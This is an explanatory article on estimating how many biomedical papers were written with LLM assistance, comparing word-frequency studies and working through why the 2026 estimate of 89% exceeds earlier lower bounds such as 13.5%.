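# Why the 2026 estimate of 89% LLM use in biomedical papers exceeds earlier estimates

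## The 89% figure and the lower figures before it

Large language models (LLMs) are programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that write and revise text. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and scientists soon began using it and its rivals on their manuscripts, mostly to polish their English or translate their text, but sometimes to draft whole passages. Gray (2025) points out in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that authors often do not disclose this use, so researchers must infer how common it is from the published text. Since early 2024, several research groups have done this, mainly by counting words, and their estimates range from about 1% to 89% of papers.

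Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Dmitry Kobak published the 89% estimate in August 2026, in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. It covers the full texts of open-access biomedical papers dated December 2025. Their estimates for whole years are 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. December 2025 is the last and highest point in this steep rise, so the 77% is a fairer comparison with the yearly averages in other studies.

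Two of the three researchers who produced the 2026 estimate had worked on a much lower one a year earlier. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) concluded that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had been processed with an LLM. The new estimate for 2024 is almost four times that.

Darth Sahara (2026), in *9 из 10 научных биомедицинских статей к концу 2025 года*, a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, gave the source of the papers as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers and their abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues instead used the open-access part of PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of full texts, and kept just under 1.2 million papers dated 2017 or later. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), who used the same archive in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*,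 warn that results from it may not hold for journals outside open access, such as *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*.

In the 89% estimate, "LLM-assisted" describes any paper whose authors used an LLM to write, edit or translate any part of it, however small. Monnerat (2026) writes in the newsletter article *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* that the method cannot distinguish a grammar fix from a ghostwritten discussion section. Speaking of detection in general, Gray told 王 (2026), for the *China Science Daily* report *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, that LLM-processed papers share similar textual features however much of the writing the LLM did, which makes it hard for journals to screen out the poor ones. The figure therefore does not mean that AI wrote 89% of papers. Most of those authors may have used an LLM only to tidy their English, and word counts cannot show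 whether they did.

### How word counts become a percentage

LLMs favour certain words, and those words became more common in scientific prose after ChatGPT appeared. Kobak and colleagues found "delves" in 2024 abstracts 28 times as often as the earlier trend predicted. "Potential" was already too common to multiply like that, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Both are marker words, which are style words whose use rose sharply after ChatGPT. Subject words are excluded because their use can rise without any change in writing tools. "Covid" and "pandemic", for example, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 because scientists had a new subject to write about.

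Researchers usually track a marker word by its document frequency, the share of texts that contain it at least once. A paper that uses the word ten times counts the same as a paper that uses it once. Kousha and Thelwall report that forms of "underscore" appeared in 3.6% of PMC open-access papers in 2022 and in about 20% in 2024. The measure also works for a set of words. A search for "additionally OR crucial OR valuable", one of Gray's examples, finds every paper with any of the three. Document frequency also depends on length, since a long text has more chances to contain a given word. In the titles, abstracts and keywords of the Scopus index, "underscore" reached only 2.9% in 2024. The two databases cover different literature, so length may not explain all of that difference, but a document frequency is hard to interpret without knowing what text the researchers searched.

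People wrote "underscore" before ChatGPT, of course, and some would have gone on writing it. The observed document frequency, *q*, therefore has to be set against a human baseline, *p*_human, which is the document frequency one would expect had LLMs never existed. Nobody can look this up. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, quotes researchers who put the difficulty well: the human frequency "stopped being observable in November 2022". They add that every estimate in this literature consequently rests on the model its makers chose for the baseline. (Their own estimate is that over half of recent astronomy papers had LLM assistance.)

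The word "additionally" shows how such a projection works. In Dimensions, a database of papers from all disciplines, Gray found it in 13.8% of papers in 2016 and 14.2% in 2017. Its frequency kept growing by at most 9% a year through 2022, then grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Gray assumes that the fastest annual growth before ChatGPT would have continued, and counts anything above that projection as surplus. Kobak and colleagues instead draw a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 frequencies and extend it to 2024. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give different estimates.

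The frequency gap, *q* − *p*_human, is a word's observed frequency minus its baseline frequency. It gives a lower bound on prevalence (β in the formulas), the true share of LLM-assisted papers in a collection. Suppose the baseline predicts a word in 10 of 100 abstracts and it appears in 15. If the method's assumptions hold, at least 5% of the abstracts were LLM-assisted. The true share could be 10% or 60%, because an LLM can rework an abstract without adding that word, or add it to an abstract whose author would have used it anyway.

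The 13.5% figure is a lower bound on β, while the 52%, 77% and 89% figures are estimates of β itself and could be too high or too low. Holzwarth and colleagues obtain these estimates by rescaling the frequency gap. "At least 13.5%" and "52%" therefore do not contradict each other, but the words "at least" are easy to lose. Even Gray, a careful reader of this literature, writes "around 13.5%" in one place and "at least 13.5%" in another.

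None of this shows whether a particular paper was written with an LLM. Gray found "potential" in more than 40% of the papers published in 2023, so the word's presence in one paper is almost no evidence of LLM use. As Gray says of individual papers with marker words, "sometimes, humans simply *do* write like that". Kobak and colleagues took their approach from studies of excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Such a comparison can show that thousands more people died than usual, but not which deaths were the extra ones. Similarly, a surplus of papers containing "crucial" doesn't show which of them contain the word because of an LLM.

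### Estimates from 2023 to 2025

In 2024, Gray first estimated that between 1.2% and 1.6% of 2023 papers showed signs of LLM phrasing. The 2025 study examined papers from 2024 and used words that were still becoming more common. Authors had begun to drop the best-known markers after the press wrote about them. Gray counted papers containing at least two of eight words, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "noteworthy". Based on past growth, Gray expected about 849,000 such papers in 2024. The Dimensions database contained about 1,580,000, a surplus of about 731,000, or 12.2% of that year's papers. As a check, Gray ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs have no obvious reason to favour, and found a surplus of 0.6%.

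That check makes it unlikely that a change in the database produced the surplus, but 12% is still not a measurement of prevalence. Gray's other word sets gave estimates from 2.4% to 11.6% for the same papers, and a paper that an LLM had edited without leaving two of the eight words could not add to the total. Gray's summary, "more than 10%", is safer to use.

The 16% often attributed to Kousha and Thelwall corresponds to the rise of one term, "underscore", from 3.6% to about 20% of PMC papers in two years. They tracked twelve terms and did not estimate the overall prevalence of LLM use. They also say they cannot tell from their data whether text was edited by an LLM or written unaided by people following a wider fashion for LLM-like prose.

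Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used a mixture model, which treats a collection of texts as a blend of human and LLM writing and estimates the share of each. For September 2024, they estimated that LLMs had substantially altered 22.5% of sentences in abstracts of computer science preprints and 8.9% of sentences in abstracts in the Nature portfolio of journals. Corrections of spelling and grammar did not count as substantial changes. If an LLM rewrote two sentences of a ten-sentence abstract, Liang and colleagues would count only those two sentences, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues would aim to count the whole text as LLM-assisted.

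Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto produced the closest thing to a precedent for the new figures in 2026. Siler scored 7.3 million full-text articles from four publishers on how densely they used 228 words typical of LLM output, and estimated that 57% of the articles published in 2025 showed LLM influence, up from 12% in 2023. The 57% estimate includes articles with slight traces of LLM influence as well as articles that an LLM wrote almost entirely.

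| Study | Period | Text examined | Collection | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 2024 | Full paper | Dimensions, all fields | Surplus of papers with at least two of eight marker words | 12% |
| Kobak and colleagues | 2024 | Abstract | PubMed | Lower bound on LLM-assisted abstracts | At least 13.5% |
| Kousha and Thelwall | 2022 to 2024 | Full paper | PMC, open access | Rise in papers containing "underscore" | About 16 percentage points |
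| Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | Abstract | arXiv, computer science | Share of sentences substantially modified by an LLM | 22.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | Abstract | Nature portfolio | Share of sentences substantially modified by an LLM | 8.9% |
| Siler | 2023; 2024; 2025 | Full paper | Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI, PLoS | Share of articles with LLM-influenced language | 12%; 36%; 57% |
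| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2023; 2024; 2025; December 2025 | Full paper | PMC, open access | Estimated share of LLM-assisted papers | 19%; 52%; 77%; 89% |

Later studies report higher numbers partly because more people now use LLMs, and the figures within each of the last two rows rise steeply. But most of the disagreement remains when comparing estimates for the same year. For 2024, the full-paper figures range from Gray's 12% to 52%, with Siler's at 36%. For 2023, Gray's first estimate was less than 2%, while Holzwarth and colleagues reported 19%.

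According to 王, Kobak at first suspected that the team had miscalculated, and he accepted the new result only after checking the numbers repeatedly. Other researchers whom the newspaper consulted found a high figure plausible, given how widely people now use LLMs, but cautioned that these papers may not represent the scientific literature as a whole.

The 89% estimate could be higher than the earlier figures because of the formula that converts word counts into a percentage, the use of whole papers instead of abstracts, the choice of papers, the date, or differences in what each team set out to measure. Error in the 89% estimate could also explain part of the gap.

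## Why counting excess words gave 13.5% for 2024

Kobak and colleagues analyzed 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They first removed strings such as "How to cite this article" from about 287,000 abstracts. A journal may start adding such strings in a certain year, and the resulting rise in those words would look like a change in how scientists write. The team then recorded which words each abstract contained and focused on the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024.

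The team calculated each word's 2024 baseline by adding twice its rise from 2021 to 2022 to its 2022 frequency. A word in 4% of abstracts in 2021 and 5% in 2022 therefore got a baseline of 7%. If a word had become less common, the team used its 2022 frequency as the baseline. This gives a higher baseline than extending the decline would, which tends to lower the estimate of LLM use. The team left out 2023 because LLMs could already have affected word frequencies that year.

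A word counted as "excess" if its observed frequency was more than one percentage point above the baseline, or if the ratio between the two was unusually large. No word rose that far above its baseline in percentage points in any year from 2013 to 2019. In 2024, 454 words met at least one of these criteria, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. The team sorted all 900 excess words found since 2013 into style words and subject words by hand. They did this without seeing which year each word came from, because knowing that a word had risen in 2024 might have biased them towards calling it a style word. The 2024 list contained 379 style words, two thirds of them verbs.

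Any one of these words gives a lower bound by itself, such as 4.1% for "findings" and 3.7% for "crucial". Adding such figures together would be a mistake, because the same abstract can contain both words. The team instead counted the abstracts with at least one word from a set and compared that share with the share expected for the whole set. Testing every possible set would have taken too much computing, so they built two by simpler means:

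- The rare set contains every style word below a certain frequency. The team tried different cut-offs and got the largest gap at 2%, which let in 291 words. The frequency gap was 13.6 percentage points.
- The common set contains ten words, which the team picked by hand to make the gap as large as possible: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". The gap was 13.4 points.

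The two estimates average 13.5%. They come from sets with no words in common, and Kobak and colleagues take their close agreement as a sign that the result is robust. The agreement makes it unlikely that a few odd words, or choosing the words by hand, produced the figure. But it is only weak evidence that the true share is near 13.5%, because both sets could miss most of the LLM-assisted abstracts.

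Some readers still took the number as a maximum. The publisher's press release, reprinted on the science news portal Scimex in *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10*, puts the figure at "as much as 13.5%".

### Why the gap is only a lower bound

Let *p*_LLM be the document frequency of a marker set in LLM-assisted texts. A collection contains a share β of these texts, and the rest are unassisted. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore write the observed frequency as

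*q* = (1 − β) × *p*_human + β × *p*_LLM

Subtracting *p*_human from both sides gives the frequency gap:

*q* − *p*_human = β × (*p*_LLM − *p*_human)

The gap equals the prevalence only if every LLM-assisted text contains a marker word and no text would have contained one otherwise. In practice the difference in brackets is well below 1, and the gap shrinks in proportion. The missing part has two components:

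β − gap = β × (1 − *p*_LLM) + β × *p*_human

The first term is the LLM-assisted texts that contain no marker word. The second is the LLM-assisted texts that would have contained one even without an LLM, so they don't add to the surplus.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 papers, 500 of them LLM-assisted, and the marker set has a *p*_human of 0.60 and a *p*_LLM of 0.98. Markers then appear in 300 of the unassisted papers and 490 of the assisted ones, for a total of 790. Without any LLM use, 600 papers would be expected to contain a marker, so the gap is 19 points although the prevalence is 50%. The gap misses 310 assisted papers, 10 because they contain no marker and 300 because that many would have contained one without an LLM.

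A rare word has the opposite problem, because most LLM-assisted papers don't contain it. If people would use the word in 1% of papers and it appears in 11% of LLM-assisted ones, the gap in the same collection is just 5 points. The baseline now accounts for only 5 of the missed papers, and the other 445 never contained the word.

This trade-off explains why the rare set worked best at a cut-off of 2%. Including words that are more common catches more of the LLM-assisted abstracts, but it also raises the baseline, which eventually outweighs the gain. The largest gap is the best compromise between missing LLM-assisted abstracts and raising the baseline, but it can still fall far short of β. Holzwarth and colleagues checked this with simulated texts in which they knew the true prevalence of LLM use, and the largest gap strongly underestimated it.

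There is also direct evidence of texts without marker words. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers?*, an earlier conference version of their study, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) examined Scopus papers whose authors acknowledged using ChatGPT. In 70% of these papers, the title and abstract contained none of the twelve tracked terms. Some of these authors may have used ChatGPT only on other parts of the paper, or for something other than writing, so 70% may overstate how often the terms miss text written with ChatGPT. Still, if every author in Scopus had used ChatGPT as these authors did, searching titles and abstracts for those terms would have found only about 30% of the papers.

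The 13.5% is compatible with a wide range of true values. If *p*_LLM exceeded *p*_human by 0.5, the prevalence among 2024 abstracts would be 27%, and if the difference were 0.25, it would be 54%. Nobody can observe *p*_LLM in published papers, because nobody knows which ones are LLM-assisted, and Kobak and colleagues did not try to estimate it. Holzwarth and colleagues put the prevalence in 2024 abstracts at 31%. They used PMC rather than all of PubMed, so the two figures do not describe quite the same papers, but 31% would fit a gap of 13.5 points if *p*_LLM exceeded *p*_human by about 0.44, which is an ordinary value.

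Both versions of the study said the true fraction was probably above their lower bound. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), the first version, had data only to the end of June 2024. It reported a lower bound of 10% and added that the true fraction was "likely much higher". The published article raised the bound to 13.5% and changed the wording to "likely higher".

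Kobak and colleagues found lower bounds that varied greatly between groups of papers, from about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. They argued that overall use may be closer to the highest of these values, because native English speakers might use LLMs just as often but delete the unnatural words. In the formula, such editing lowers *p*_LLM and leaves β unchanged. This is a guess, and they acknowledged that some groups may really use LLMs more than others. Still, the team already suspected a prevalence above 30% a year before the new estimate.

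### A similar result in civil engineering

Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, applied nearly the same method to 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025. They identified style words that appeared more often than their 2010–2022 trend predicted, then searched for the set of rare words and the set of common words with the largest gaps.

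For 2024, the rare set had 66 words and a gap of 17.2 points. The common set had six words ("enhance", "employ", "address", "impact", "utilize" and "within") and a gap of 13.3 points. The average is 15.3%. For 2025, new sets had gaps of 28.5 and 25.4 points, or 26.9% on average.

Sanger and Maurer point out that these figures are close to the biomedical one. The similarity supports the finding of a vocabulary shift, which evidently isn't limited to medicine. It can't confirm the level of LLM use, because the method misses some use in the same two ways in any field. Sanger and Maurer nevertheless describe 15.3% and 26.9% of the abstracts as "likely LLM-influenced", without adding "at least".

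They compared the word sets with their actual frequency in 2022 and did not project it forward, so any ordinary growth after 2022 counts as LLM influence. This raises the result a little, and they note that many of the words were already becoming more common. They also averaged the two gaps, which lowers the result. If both gaps are valid lower bounds, the larger one is more informative. Using the average instead makes a difference of only 0.1 points for Kobak and colleagues, but about 2 points here.

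Sanger and Maurer also used a stricter test to pick out individual abstracts for a study of style. It required at least two common and two rare marker words in the same abstract. This brought the average false alarm rate for the years before 2023 below 1%, and the test flagged 11.9% of abstracts in 2024 and 18.8% in 2025. These figures are lower because the stricter test also misses more LLM-assisted abstracts. For example, one with three markers can now fail.

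### Why full texts did not produce high figures

Using full papers instead of abstracts does not necessarily solve the problem. A longer text gives an LLM more room to leave a marker, but it raises *p*_human as well as *p*_LLM, and the gap depends on the difference between them.

Gray's counts show both losses in real data. Gray sorted fifteen marker words by how common they were and how fast their use had grown, then searched for them in the full texts of about six million articles from 2024 in Dimensions. The expected numbers are based on Gray's projection from the fastest growth before ChatGPT.

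| Articles containing | Expected in 2024 (millions) | Found in 2024 (millions) | Surplus, as share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "potential", "significant" or "these" | 3.73 | 4.09 | 5.9% |
| "capabilities", "comprehensive", "effectively" or "enhance" | 2.27 | 2.74 | 7.8% |
| "additionally", "crucial" or "valuable" | 1.95 | 2.62 | 11.2% |
| "invaluable", "methodically", "noteworthy", "pivotal" or "strategically" | 0.42 | 0.85 | 7.0% |
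| Any two of the last five words | 0.03 | 0.18 | 2.4% |
| Any two of the last eight words | 0.85 | 1.58 | 12.2% |

The words in the first row were so common that about 62% of articles would have contained at least one without an LLM, so most LLM-assisted articles don't add to the excess. Use of the five rarer words in the fourth row doubled, but 86% of articles still contained none of them. The words in the third row work better because their frequency is between these two extremes.

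Requiring two words instead of one lowers both frequencies. With the three words in the third row, the surplus rises only from 11.2% to 11.6%. With the five rarer words, it falls from 7.0% to 2.4%, since few texts of any kind contain two of them. Gray chose this design to be conservative, as two marker words are less likely to appear by chance. The generous growth assumption is also conservative, since it lets the expected share in the last row grow by 11.5% a year.

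A word list that works for one length of text may also fail on another. When Gray searched only titles and abstracts for two of the eight words, the surplus dropped from 12.2% to 1.4%. An abstract is usually too short to contain two such words, even if an LLM wrote it, so the drop is not evidence that authors rarely used LLMs on abstracts.

In the first study, *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024), Gray reported "at least 60,000 papers" for 2023 but recognised that the word list was limited and that more keywords could raise the number.

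Kousha and Thelwall tracked only 12 words but searched a wide range of material. They took seven terms from earlier studies, such as "delve" and "pivotal", and added five of their own after screening about 1,000 candidates. They then searched six databases, along with the main text of more than 2.4 million PMC papers from 2021 to July 2025. The 16-point rise in 2024, however, is for "underscore" alone. The word was rare before ChatGPT, so the rise underestimates LLM use almost entirely because many LLM-assisted papers never use the word. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right that 52% of PMC papers from 2024 were LLM-assisted, "underscore" appeared in roughly a third of those papers because of LLMs. By 2025 the word was in nearly 30% of PMC papers, up from about 3% in 2022, which implies that at least about 27% of papers were LLM-assisted.

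Adding the other eleven terms would have raised the bound, but by less than the sum of their separate increases, because the terms tend to appear in the same papers. In 2024, "underscore" appeared in 59% of the papers containing "delve" and 49% of those containing "pivotal", up from 7% and 5% in 2022. This overlap strengthens the case that LLMs are behind the increase, since words with a common source would be expected to appear together. It also means that each additional term mostly finds papers already counted. A short list can therefore miss a large group of LLM-assisted papers that contain none of its words, and a fixed list can become outdated as LLMs and their users change which words they use.

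A long list of marker words removes most of that loss, but many papers contain at least one of the words even without LLMs. For their comparison of countries, Holzwarth and colleagues searched full PMC papers for 251 marker words. At least one appeared in 83% of the papers from 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In the United Kingdom the share was 91%, so it could rise by only about 9 points even if every British author used an LLM. Across all countries, the share rose to 95% in 2025. The usual excess-word method would subtract the 2022 share from this and give a lower bound of about 12%, almost the same as Gray's figure for the year before. Holzwarth and colleagues instead divided the rise by the share of papers that would have had no marker without LLMs, and estimated a prevalence of 68% from the same word counts.

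## How the 2026 study turned a lower bound into an estimate

The main new step in the 2026 method is dividing by the share of papers expected to have no marker. Holzwarth and colleagues reused the 379 style words from the 2025 study, after confirming that almost all of them had also become more common in PMC abstracts by 2025. The list leaves out any word that newer LLMs favour but that was not yet rising in 2024. But no word was chosen for its frequency in 2025, so a chance rise that year could not have put a word on the list.

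Holzwarth and colleagues changed the baseline by fitting a straight line to the five years from 2018 to 2022 and extending it to 2025, instead of extending the rise from 2021 to 2022. For monthly estimates, such as December 2025, they fit the line to 60 monthly points instead of five yearly ones. For a set of words, they fit it to the share of papers containing any of them. A single odd year affects a five-year line less than a two-year one, but the method still depends on the trend holding for three years after the last data point.

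### From the frequency gap to a higher bound

As before, the frequency gap *q* − *p*_human equals β × (*p*_LLM − *p*_human), where *p*_LLM is the document frequency in LLM-assisted texts. Solving for the prevalence gives

β = (*q* − *p*_human) / (*p*_LLM − *p*_human)

Counting supplies *q* and the fitted line supplies *p*_human, but *p*_LLM remains unknown. Holzwarth and colleagues put 1 in its place. No document frequency can exceed 1, so this makes the denominator as large as it could possibly be and the result as small as it could be:

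β ≥ (*q* − *p*_human) / (1 − *p*_human)

The 2026 study uses the word "these" as an example. In December 2025, the word appeared in 50% of PMC abstracts, while the line predicted 33%, a frequency gap of 17 points. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67, the predicted share of abstracts without the word, gives a new lower bound of 25%.

Of every 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained "these" even without LLMs, so LLM use could add the word only to the other 67. Seventeen of those 67, or 25%, gained it. If LLM use was just as common among the other 33, at least 25 of the 100 abstracts were LLM-assisted.

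The division makes up for the LLM-assisted texts that would have had a marker anyway, but not for those without one. The shortfall that remains is

β × (1 − *p*_LLM) / (1 − *p*_human)

This is small when LLM-assisted texts lack a marker much less often than human texts do. Four invented cases, each with a true prevalence of 50%, show how much that matters.

| Marker set | *p*_human | *p*_LLM | Observed *q* | Frequency gap | New bound |
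|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 1% | 11% | 6% | 5 points | 5% |
| Medium set | 60% | 98% | 79% | 19 points | 47.5% |
| Large set, nearly always present in LLM-assisted texts | 95% | 99.9% | 97.45% | 2.45 points | 49% |
| Large set, sometimes absent from LLM-assisted texts | 95% | 98% | 96.5% | 1.5 points | 30% |

For a rare word, the division changes almost nothing because there is hardly any baseline to correct for. The formula can give a high answer only with sets of words. With the large set in the third row, the frequency gap has almost vanished and the new bound is nearly exact. But the last row shows that a high *p*_LLM is not enough. In that row, 98% of LLM-assisted texts contain a marker, but the 2% that don't are still large compared with the 5% of human texts that don't.

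### The search for the best set of words

Holzwarth and colleagues formed their sets like the 2025 study's rare set, by taking every marker word below a frequency threshold. They tried 19 thresholds. Raising the threshold only adds words, so both *q* and *p*_human rise as the sets grow. They calculated the bound for 2025 from each set and kept the highest bound that was stable enough.

The choice of word set alone changed the 2025 estimate by nine points. To compare countries, the team used a list of 251 words. They set its threshold two steps below the best one for full papers, because the best set gave unreliable results for small groups. This shorter list gave 68%, against 77% with the best set.

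Very large marker sets become unusable because the divisor, 1 − *p*_human, gets too small. Suppose the line predicts that 95% of papers contain a marker, and researchers find one in 97.5%. The formula gives 50%. If the true baseline was 96%, the right answer is 37.5%, and if it was 94%, 58%. A one-point error in the baseline therefore moves the result by about 8 to 12 points. At a baseline of 99%, an error of the same size could make the estimate useless.

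The team therefore discarded every set with a standard error above 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and every set whose baseline reached 99.9%. The standard error combines the counting error in *q*, which is tiny in a collection this large, with the uncertainty of the projection. For yearly data, the projection to 2025 has a standard error about 1.9 times the typical scatter of the five points around their line. Five points give only a rough estimate of that scatter, so a set can pass the cut-off just because its points happen to line up well.

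The standard error includes the scatter around the trend line and the uncertainty of its slope, so Saad and Ting (2026) overstate their objection in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* when they say the method reports no uncertainty for extending the trend. But the standard error does not account for the possibility that human usage stopped following a straight line after 2022, which is the more serious risk.

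The preprint's printed formula for this standard error contains a mistake. It should multiply the variances of *q* and *p*_human by the squares of the corresponding derivatives, but it leaves out the squares. One of the derivatives is negative, so according to the printed formula, a less certain baseline would make the estimate more certain. The formula also can't produce the errors the team reports for whole years, which range from 0.01 to 0.05, because it gives at most about 0.003 for a year with 100,000 papers.

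With the squares in place, the variance of the estimate is

*q*(1 − *q*) / [*n*(1 − *p*_human)²] + (1 − *q*)² × Var(*p*_human) / (1 − *p*_human)⁴

where *n* is the number of papers. If the baseline is the main source of uncertainty, the errors for 2023, 2024 and 2025 should then be in a ratio of roughly 5 to 3.4 to 1.9. For full papers the preprint reports 5, 4 and 2 percentage points. The team very probably used the correct formula in its calculations and made the slip only in writing it down, in which case it has no effect on the 89%.

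The same ratio explains why the estimates become more precise even though the baseline is projected further ahead each year. An error in the baseline affects the estimate in proportion to the share of papers that the method does not classify as LLM-assisted. That share fell from 81% in 2023 to 23% in 2025, faster than the projection's uncertainty grew.

### Why the highest stable bound became an estimate

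The result so far is still a lower bound. Holzwarth and colleagues observed that the highest stable value typically came from a set of words with *q* close to 1, meaning that nearly every text from 2025 contained at least one of them. LLM-assisted texts contain markers more often than the average text, so *p*_LLM must be even closer to 1. They conclude that replacing *p*_LLM with 1 changes the result little, and they report the highest stable bound as the estimate of β.

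They describe the method as "assumption-free", but this step is an assumption, which they introduce with the words "we assume". It is also incomplete, because *p*_LLM has to be much closer to 1 than *p*_human is. With a baseline of 95%, as in the last row of the table, a *p*_LLM of 98% makes the estimate two fifths lower than the true prevalence.

For full papers, the size of the December 2025 estimate limits how much it can have missed. True prevalence cannot have been above 100%, so if the baseline is right, an estimate of 89% recovers at least 89% of the true value. The team used the same set of words for every year. If those words appeared in LLM-assisted papers at least as reliably in 2024 as in December 2025, the 2024 estimate of 52% means a true share of no more than about 58%. The limit is looser for abstracts. Their December estimate was 68%, so the same reasoning puts the true share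 for 2024 between 31% and 46%.

Measuring *p*_LLM directly would avoid the assumption, but that requires LLM-assisted texts that resemble the ones researchers publish. Lee (2026) tried this in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, using 1,437 Korean abstracts that models from three providers had written or revised for the study. When Lee estimated *p*_LLM using abstracts drafted from a title, the published abstracts from January to August 2026 implied a prevalence between 77% and 97%, with error ranges extending from 58% to above 100%. With abstracts that a model had only polished, no prevalence up to 100% could explain the observed words.

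So *p*_LLM depends heavily on what authors ask an LLM to do. The 2026 estimator is meant to count every paper with any LLM help, however slight. Lightly polished papers may contain few extra markers, which lowers *p*_LLM. To the extent that such papers are common, the estimate is too low.

Taking the maximum has the opposite effect. Lee points out that the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, because choosing the largest selects for estimates with upward errors. Lee's remedy was to choose the marker words in one half of the journals and measure them in the other half. Holzwarth and colleagues did not split their papers like this. Their cut-off limits this bias, since every estimate that passes it has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, and the 19 sets overlap so much that their errors largely move together. They also chose the threshold for each part of the paper only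 once, on the 2025 data, and then reused it, so the 52% for 2024 is not the maximum of a search through 2024 data. Luck in the search might explain an excess of a few points, but hardly the gap between 52% and 13.5%.

### What the formula measures

A little algebra turns the estimator into a form that is easier to interpret:

(*q* − *p*_human) / (1 − *p*_human) = 1 − (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*_human)

Here 1 − *q* is the share of papers without any marker word, and 1 − *p*_human is the share expected without LLMs. An estimate of 89% means that the share of papers without any marker word was 11% of the expected share. For instance, if the expected share was 10%, only 1.1% of the December 2025 papers lacked a marker word.

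With the 251-word set, the share of papers without a marker fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025. Comparing these two shares directly would give an estimate of 71%. But the share with a marker was already rising before ChatGPT, and the fitted line puts the expected share without one at about 16% for 2025, which lowers the estimate to 68%.

The method measures how far the share of papers containing none of the listed marker words has fallen. Adding a single "notably" to a paper that had no marker words changes how the paper is counted, but adding 30 marker words to a paper that already had one does not. The method is therefore sensitive to slight LLM use, provided that use adds a marker word. A large majority of papers would be expected to contain a marker word even without an LLM, so the estimate covers them only by assuming that they resemble the rest.

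People who would have written without marker words might be more inclined to use an LLM than people who would have used them. Holzwarth and colleagues report figures by country that suggest this. In 2022, 8% of papers from countries with a majority of native English speakers had none of the 251 marker words, compared with 21% of papers from other countries. For 2025, the estimated prevalence of LLM use was 37% in the English-speaking group and 72% in the other.

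Papers from the second group therefore count for more in a joint estimate than their number justifies. Weighting the 37% and the 72% by the number of papers in each group gives 61%. Weighting them by the number of papers expected to have no marker gives 67%, almost the same as the 68% that the team reports for the whole collection. The comparison is rough, since the paper counts cover 2017 to 2025 and exclude papers without a recorded country. But it suggests that the formula can overestimate prevalence by several points even when the baseline is correct. The "lower bound" therefore depends on the assumption that LLM users would otherwise have used about as many marker words as everyone else. The problem shrinks as use approaches 100% in every group, so it should affect the 89% for December less than the estimates for earlier years.

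### The simulation

Holzwarth and colleagues checked the method on 100,000 simulated texts, close to the number of papers in a typical year of their sample. The simulation used 500 words, all of them markers, and each text was a row of 500 yes-or-no entries recording which of those words it contained.

The team drew each word's frequency in human texts at random from a distribution with an average of 4%, and made its frequency in LLM-assisted texts 1.5 to 6 times as high. They generated one collection of purely human texts, representing the period before ChatGPT, and another in which a chosen share β of the texts used the higher frequencies. They then applied the search over word sets, with the first collection as the baseline. The estimate was within 0.02 of β at every value they tried, from 0 to 1.

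This shows that the algebra and the search work as intended and, in particular, that taking the maximum does not by itself create a large false signal. If it did, the method would have produced a substantial estimate of LLM use for a collection that had none. But the artificial data were favourable to the method in several ways.

One assumption is that the words occurred independently of each other. On average, LLM-assisted texts used each word almost four times as often as human ones. If the words are independent, these differences multiply across a set, so if 20% of the human texts contained none of the words in a set, only about 0.2% of the assisted ones would contain none. *p*_LLM would then rise towards 1 much faster than *p*_human, as the estimator requires. But real papers differ in how much LLM help they received. Suppose that in a tenth of the assisted papers the LLM corrected a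 few commas and added no marker words. Those papers would lack a marker as often as human papers do, whatever set the researchers chose, and the estimate would be at least 10% below the true prevalence. For example, if the true prevalence were 90%, the estimate would be 81% or less.

The simulation also used the correct baseline. The team took it from human texts with the same word frequencies as the unassisted texts in the later collection, so they did not have to extrapolate a trend. The reported accuracy of 0.02 therefore excludes possible extrapolation error, the largest source of doubt about the real estimate.

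Finally, the simulated texts were all the same length, but length affects the chance of finding at least one marker. Suppose that 20% of human papers contain no marker, and that papers then become 10% longer with no other change in how people write. If the markers are scattered at random through the text, about 17% of papers would now lack one, and the formula would give an estimate of 15% LLM use even if no one used an LLM. For a larger set of markers that is missing from only 5% of human papers, the false estimate would be 26%. If papers keep getting longer at the 2018 to 2022 pace, this causes little error, because the fitted line already includes that trend. Faster growth would inflate the estimate, especially for the large sets that the search tends to select.

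Saad and Ting found a problem of this kind in astronomy. They applied the estimator to the full texts of astronomy papers with their own list of 38 marker words and got 47% for 2025. Then they ran the same calculation on ten neutral words, such as "galaxy", "observed" and "temperature", which LLM use should not make more common. The result was 51%, when it should have been close to zero. They attribute this to papers getting longer, with the median rising from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025.

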